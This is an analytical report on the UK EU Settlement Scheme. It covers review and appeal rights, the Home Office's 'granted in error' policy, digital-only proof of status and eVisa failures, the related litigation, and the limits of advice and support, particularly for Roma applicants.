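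The comparisons with other success rates need similar care. The 8% and 3.4% figures come from reviews in which reviewers could consider only the evidence that the first caseworker had seen, and Bolt found that these reviews had little or no value when the dispute was about an applicant's credibility. The 49% success rate for appeals comes from an earlier period and different kinds of decision. The scheme's high rate suggests that letting reviewers consider new evidence makes a large difference, but it doesn't show that administrative review is better than an appeal.

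Welsh and Tomlinson also objected that internal review can hide problems with first decisions from the public. Bolt found that the review unit passed on what it learned. For example, the Home Office changed the Android app after reviews showed that applicants were confused about which status they had applied for. But the Home Office published no regular figures on reviews, and the public learned the success rate only because researchers kept asking for it.

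### The appeal right and the end of administrative review

Applicants gained a right of appeal because the UK left the EU with a deal. Ministers created the right through the Immigration (Citizens' Rights Appeals) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020, using powers in the European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020. It covers applications made from 11pm on 31 January 2020. People can appeal against a refusal, including one based on conduct, or against getting pre-settled status when they believe they qualify for settled status. They can argue that the decision breaches the Withdrawal Agreement or misapplies the scheme's rules.

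This closed the two largest gaps Tomlinson had identified, but only for new applications. Anyone unhappy with a decision on an earlier application had to apply again before they could appeal.

For more than three years, most applicants could choose between a review and an appeal. The Home Office then abolished administrative review for decisions made from 5 October 2023, even though reviewers had corrected most of the decisions that people brought to them in 2019. Applicants kept the right to appeal, the slower but independent remedy that Tomlinson had favoured. Someone with pre-settled status can still make another free application for settled status. A person with no status is in a harder position because a new application now counts as late, so an appeal matters much more to them than it would have in 2019.

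Judicial review has also proved more useful than Tomlinson's argument suggests. The Home Office had granted pre-settled status to 2,677,190 people by late November 2022, according to the Public Law Project. A month later, in a single judicial review, the High Court ruled against the expiry of that status. A tribunal would have decided only the case before it, so while an appeal is the better remedy for a dispute about one person's residence, judicial review is better suited to a fault in the design of the whole scheme.

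### Status "granted in error"

The main problem with the Home Office's policy on status that it believes it granted in error is that it gives people no decision to appeal against. The Independent Monitoring Authority's *IMA statement on Expiry of Status Granted in Error* explains that officials look again at an old grant when someone with pre-settled status applies for settled status, or when a relative applies to join them. If something appears to be wrong, officials ask for evidence. If the evidence does not satisfy them, they tell the person that the grant was a mistake. Pre-settled status then expires, while people with settled status keep theirs but can no longer sponsor a family member.

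The Home Office told the Authority that it had followed this policy since 2023, but it first published guidance in November 2025. The3million's *What to do if the Home Office says your EUSS status was* (2026) gives the latest total as 1,473 people up to 30 June 2026, citing a minister's written answer to a member of the House of Lords. The Home Office contacted 95 people in March alone, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *EU citizens’ rights group begins legal challenge*.

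The3million's *We're challenging the Home Office's 'granted in error' policy* compares these people with those who qualified for pre-settled status but later stopped qualifying. People who stopped qualifying get a proportionality assessment and a right of appeal before they lose their status. People who supposedly never qualified can send evidence, but they get no proportionality assessment and no decision they can appeal. According to the3million, the Home Office is not accusing these people of lying, and some of them met the requirements all along. The3million argues that taking away a right someone already holds is a decision, whatever the Home Office calls it.

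The Independent Monitoring Authority raises two objections under the Withdrawal Agreement. Article 13(4) prevents the UK from adding its own conditions for keeping or losing residence rights, and Article 21 requires safeguards and a right of appeal when the UK restricts those rights. The Authority also wants to be sure that officials are not reopening judgments that an earlier caseworker was free to make. The Home Office says the policy is not meant to do that.

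The Home Office says people can apply for settled status and appeal if it refuses. This is a real remedy, because a tribunal could decide whether the original grant was correct. People whose cases came to light because they had applied for settled status may already have a refusal to appeal against. Others must make a new application to challenge what the Home Office has in effect already decided. If they don't apply in time, they lose their status and have to justify a late application. Anyone who had residence rights in the first place would therefore have to make the kind of second application that the High Court objected to in 2022. The remedy also does little for people with settled status, who have nothing further to apply for. Their relative would have to challenge a refusal instead.

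On 28 August 2026, the3million sent the Home Office a formal letter about the dispute, the step that normally comes before a judicial review, and gave it 14 days to respond. By 10 November, the Independent Monitoring Authority described the legal action as under way and said it would consider intervening once it had received the claim. The3million expects that, if it wins, the Home Office will have to weigh the effect on each person and offer an appeal before their status ends.

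### What Tomlinson recommends

Tomlinson's 2019 report explicitly calls only for evidence about how the scheme works in practice, which he describes as imperative, but his criticisms also imply reforms. If an appeal suits disputes about residence, applicants should have one regardless of what the UK agrees with the EU. He also criticises the lack of "joined-up thinking" between the Home Office, which makes the decisions, and the courts service, which runs the tribunals. This implies that the government should design the first decision and the means of challenging it together, starting from the mistakes that are likely to occur.

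Bolt recommended that the Home Office publish quarterly figures on administrative reviews, including those under the scheme, with their outcomes, processing times and the main reasons for rejecting requests as invalid. He also asked it to consider letting reviewers of other immigration decisions take account of new evidence, as the scheme's reviewers could. Some Home Office staff were interested in this, but the review unit did not have enough people to do it for all reviews.

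## Proving status online and getting help

A person who gets status under the scheme has to keep proving it. Employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work, and landlords in England must check that a tenant is allowed to rent. Banks, hospitals and councils may also ask for proof. These checks are part of what governments have called the "hostile environment" and later the "compliant environment", a set of policies that make life difficult for people who are in the UK illegally. For EU citizens with settled or pre-settled status, the only proof is a record on a government website. They have no card to show, and the letter announcing the decision doesn't count as proof.

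The Public Law Project's *Digital Immigration Status*, from October 2020, sets out how someone starting a job proves their status to an employer. The holder finds the right web page, confirms that their status comes from the scheme, and enters the number of the passport or identity card they applied with. They request a security code, which is sent to the phone number or email address on their account, and enter it. They then enter the employer's email address, and the employer receives another code. The employer finds a different web page and enters that code, the holder's date of birth and the company's name. They then compare the photograph on the screen with the person and save a copy of the result. Holders can now generate a nine-character "share code" and pass it on themselves.

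Any of these steps can go wrong. Holders who no longer have the phone number or email address on their account must answer security questions they set when they applied, and those who have lost their identity document must send an enquiry form and wait. If a relative or paid adviser entered their own contact details, they receive the security code. The website may also fail, as it did for several hours on 11 August 2025, according to the3million, when nobody could use it to prove their status. An employer or landlord may refuse to deal with an unfamiliar process, or prefer an applicant with a British passport. The record itself may be wrong. The3million describes a woman whose employer of more than three years suspended her without pay because her record showed her sister's name.

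### The case for digital-only proof

By 2020 the government had not set out its reasons for online proof in one place, so the Public Law Project collected them from official documents and ministers' statements. The government expected online proof to be more convenient for holders and checkers, and cheaper for the state. It would be more secure, because nobody could lose it, steal it or, in an abusive household, hide it. It would help people with dyslexia or poor sight who struggle with printed documents. The Home Office had also already used online records elsewhere in the immigration system, and it gave EU citizens until 30 June 2021 to get used to the change. The Public Law Project suggested a fifth reason, that online proof suits a scheme that is otherwise online.

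Tomlinson and Welsh (2020) had questioned the main points that May. They argued that the convenience of digital proof depends on the employer's or landlord's willingness and computer skills. Both publications draw on research by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants. In one test, 85% of landlords did not reply to a prospective tenant who needed them to use an online Home Office check, and only 3.3% replied and invited further contact. But that check took 48 hours, whereas a share code gives an answer at once, so the figures probably overstate how reluctant landlords would be to deal with someone who has digital status.

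On security, they pointed to "advice sharks" who put their own contact details on an application and then charged the applicant for access. On vulnerable people, the Public Law Project cited the government's own digital service, which had assessed an online right-to-work check in 2018 and found "a clearly identified user need for the physical card". Family members from outside the EU received a residence card under the same scheme, which weakens the argument from consistency. The Home Office described the card as "a convenient way of evidencing their status".

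Much of this showed that the government lacked evidence, not that the system would fail, and the Public Law Project accepted that the risks might take years to appear. It thought the Home Office should have issued physical proof alongside the digital record for a period, perhaps on request and for a small fee, waived for people who couldn't pay.

### Is it unlawful discrimination?

Tomlinson, Maxwell and Welsh (2021) argue in *Discrimination in digital immigration status* that the blanket refusal to give EU citizens physical proof of their status is indirect discrimination under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

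The argument starts with the people who lose out: disabled people, older people, and Gypsy, Roma and Traveller people, whom the Act protects on grounds of disability, age and race. Among adults aged 75 or over, only 30% used a smartphone, compared with 81% of all adults, and 47% had never used the internet. Official data on Roma and Traveller people are patchy, so for them the article relies on studies by community organisations. It illustrates the problem with an invented 70-year-old, B, who has a basic mobile phone and no internet connection. A letting agent asks her for a link to her status, and while she tries to work out what he means, he lets the flat to someone else. The law requires only that a larger share of older people than of other people have this trouble.

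The Home Office could still defend the policy by proving that it had eliminated the disadvantage. It pointed to the grace period, the decision letters, accessible web design and its support services. Tomlinson and colleagues reply that B won't learn to use a computer in a few months, that employers and landlords cannot accept the letters, and that good design does not help someone who never reaches the website. A helpline adviser would have to send B to a public computer and talk her through the process every time somebody asked for proof of her status.

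The other defence is justification. Tomlinson and colleagues accept convenience and security as legitimate aims, but doubt that saving money can legally justify indirect discrimination and consider it a weak justification at best. They also argue that a "mixed model" would not seriously compromise any of these three aims. Under this model, the Home Office would offer physical proof at least to people who struggle without it. They compare the government's estimate of £28 to £75 per person for a card with the roughly £380 a year that an adult needs to spend on technology and internet access for an acceptable standard of living. They also cite a 2013 tax tribunal ruling that compulsory online VAT returns discriminated against older and disabled people and those in remote areas. HMRC then allowed paper or telephone returns where online filing was not reasonably practicable.

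The £380 comparison is weak because it covers a laptop, a smartphone and home broadband, and someone who rarely has to prove their status could borrow a phone. The tax ruling is better support, but a VAT return concerns only the business and HMRC, whereas proof of immigration status has to satisfy a third party.

The best answer to the article is that an online record can be kept up to date, while a card becomes wrong whenever the Home Office extends the holder's pre-settled status or upgrades it automatically. A careful employer would therefore have to check online anyway. Cards for all 4.7 million EU citizens who held status in March 2021 would also have cost roughly £130 million to £350 million on the government's estimates, and the Withdrawal Agreement expressly allows digital proof. This is a good case against giving everyone a card, but a much weaker one against giving cards to the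 minority who can't use the website, especially those with settled status, which has no expiry date. As the article points out, people who can't use the website have no proof at all without physical proof.

### From the scheme to the eVisa

The Home Office has since extended digital-only proof, called an eVisa, to most migrants. Most physical residence permits expired on 31 December 2024, and from 1 June 2025 people could no longer travel on them. The Home Office put the number of eVisa holders at about seven million in July 2025. The3million thinks at least ten million is more accurate, because 5.8 million people have status under the scheme and another 4.3 million had created accounts to get an eVisa.

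Nobody outside the Home Office can say how often the system fails. The3million runs a tool for reporting problems, and Open Rights Group (2025) quoted some of its figures in a letter to the Information Commissioner. Between April and June 2025, 36.5% of reports concerned linking an identity document to the eVisa and 21.2% concerned viewing it. In about 71% of reports, the person had already tried the Home Office's phone line, webchat or email without solving the problem. Because people use the tool when something has gone wrong, the figures show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The Home Office told the3million in December 2025 that it would start publishing data on error reports in spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors*. On 4 June it still expected to publish the data that month.

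For *Exclusion by Design*, Ozkul and Godin (2025) interviewed 40 migrants with various kinds of status. Some found the eVisa easy to use, but most of the effects interviewees described were negative. Some employers and landlords didn't understand share codes or refused to deal with them. People who often changed jobs or homes suffered most, because they needed codes most often. A few interviewees avoided pay rises or new contracts because they feared what a new check might trigger. Supermarket staff had even asked for share codes as identification, although the codes are not meant for that.

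Wrong records have been a recurring problem. In March 2025 a software change meant to fix one bug locked some people out of their accounts and attached incorrect information to others. That August, the3million and ILPA complained to the Home Office about a bug that made settled status appear as pre-settled.

The clearest example began in February 2026, when the Home Office changed the software that extended pre-settled status to prepare for the new automated process it was about to introduce. The Home Office kept granting extensions correctly, but the online accounts of some people whose status was due to expire in April still showed the old grant. It applied a fix on 19 March, discovered in April that the fix had not fully updated some accounts, and had corrected those by early June.

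People whose accounts the Home Office corrected in March probably lost little, because their old grant had not yet run out. Those whose accounts were still wrong in April had the right to stay and work, but once the old expiry date passed, their only official proof was a record of an expired grant. The Home Office says the extension errors affected a minority and that it dealt with them promptly, but it doesn't say in its letter how many people were affected or what happened to them in the meantime.

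A card would not necessarily have helped these people, because one issued with the original grant would have shown the old expiry date. They needed a document that confirmed the extension and that employers could accept while the Home Office repaired their accounts. The3million proposes a secure QR code that holders could keep on a phone or print, and checkers could scan with an app. This would help during an outage or when someone can't log in, but a code generated from a faulty record would contain the same error.

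### The court challenge

Two people with eVisa problems took the Home Office to court over its refusal to offer any other proof of status. One was a refugee who had survived trafficking and the other a vulnerable adult, according to Computer Weekly. Mr Justice Eyre dismissed their claim on 30 March 2026. According to the summary of *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), the Administrative Court accepted that mistakes in eVisas cause "real hardship" and can affect a person's ability to work, rent, open a bank account or get free NHS care. The claimants argued that the Home Secretary had discretion to issue physical proof and had unlawfully closed her mind to using it. The judge held that the regulations allowed her to choose the electronic form for everyone. The claimants also argued that the policy was irrational, but the judge found that people could legitimately disagree about whether the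 system needed a backup.

The ruling does not settle the 2021 article's argument, because neither ground was discrimination. The government can defeat a rationality challenge more easily than one in which it must show that a disadvantage to a protected group is proportionate. The Independent Monitoring Authority also noted before the hearing that the claimants held status outside the scheme and did not rely on the Withdrawal Agreement.

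In an earlier case that was about the scheme, a court in Northern Ireland in 2019 refused permission for a challenge by a person whose mental health problems could make the online process hard to manage. The judge called the case "premature" because the system was under continuing review. That reason is weaker now that millions of people have relied on the system for years.

### Legal aid, advice and technical help

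The last part of Tomlinson's 2019 report covers the help available to applicants. The government had not clarified whether they could get legal aid. Lucy Frazer, then a justice minister, expected most cases to be straightforward and pointed to exceptional case funding, which can pay for a lawyer if, for example, refusing it would breach a person's human rights. The Home Office also offered up to £9 million in grants to 57 voluntary and community organisations to tell vulnerable people about the scheme and help them apply.

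Giving immigration advice without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Tomlinson saw good reason for strict regulation, because incompetent and dishonest advisers had done a lot of harm, but he worried that it would also deter competent people. In early 2019 the regulator created a lighter form of registration for organisations, mainly charities, that wanted to advise only on the scheme. They did not have to sit the usual written exam, and the regulator aimed to decide applications within four to six weeks. The authorisation lasted two years.

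Applicants who struggled with the technology could get "assisted digital" help from a contractor, We Are Digital, by phone, at community venues or at home. The helpers could not give legal advice, and some people doubted that they could keep technical help separate from it. A helper could show Marta, the carer in the earlier example, how to upload a document, but telling her which documents would cover her 22 months without payroll records, or whether to accept pre-settled status, would probably count as immigration advice.

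Tomlinson therefore expected the limits on support to affect disadvantaged applicants most. People with complete records and good English could often apply without help, but those with patchy records needed someone to work out what was missing and whether to challenge the result. If they couldn't pay a solicitor, they had to rely on a charity being able to take them on.

### Evidence from Roma applicants

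Later research supports this prediction. Parker, Bica and Fuseini (2025), in *Roma EU citizens and the United Kingdom's EU settlement scheme*, interviewed 15 advisers, surveyed 36 frontline workers and questioned about 50 Roma in Sheffield, Rotherham and London. Over 80% of the Roma needed help to apply. Many Roma work for cash, so the automated check often fails for them. Many also have no bank account and live with relatives whose names are on the bills, so they have few documents to offer instead. Rough sleepers, some children and women who had not worked often had no evidence.

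The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it with the help of support groups, so the 80% figure may not hold for Roma across the country. They point out that more isolated communities had fewer organisations through which to reach them. But the Home Office acknowledged in 2020 that digital evidence of status might put Roma people at a particular disadvantage.

The government provided more support than Tomlinson had seen announced, giving £19.5 million to 72 organisations by 2023. It then began winding down the funding, just as it tightened the rules for late applicants. Since August 2023, not knowing about the scheme, speaking little English or lacking computer skills has generally not been an acceptable reason for applying late. The people still without status are likely to include many who need the most help.

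The Welsh Parliament Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Settled but not safe?* (2025) found a similar divide. Witnesses said the scheme had been straightforward for people with digital, administrative and English skills, but a significant challenge for Roma, homeless people, children in care and victims of domestic abuse, among others. The committee also heard that landlords, employers and public bodies had mistakenly turned away people who had status.

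Parker and colleagues, like the committee, fear a repeat of the Windrush scandal, in which the government denied rights to people from the Caribbean who were living in the UK lawfully but could not prove it, and deported some of them. Ministers had argued that making EU citizens apply would prevent this by giving them evidence of their status. It has done so for most people with status. The comparison with Windrush fits those who never obtained status, or who have it but cannot access the record.

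Support for this second group has always been limited. Tomlinson and colleagues warned in 2021 that the grants paid for help with applying, not with proving status afterwards. According to Open Rights Group, eVisa funding also helps people to set up an account but not to use it later. That funding fell from £4 million for the year to August 2025 to £400,000 for the six months to March 2026. The contractor that provides the help works only in English and cannot fix technical errors. The Home Office's helpline is now automated and cuts off callers who can't find their problem on the menu.
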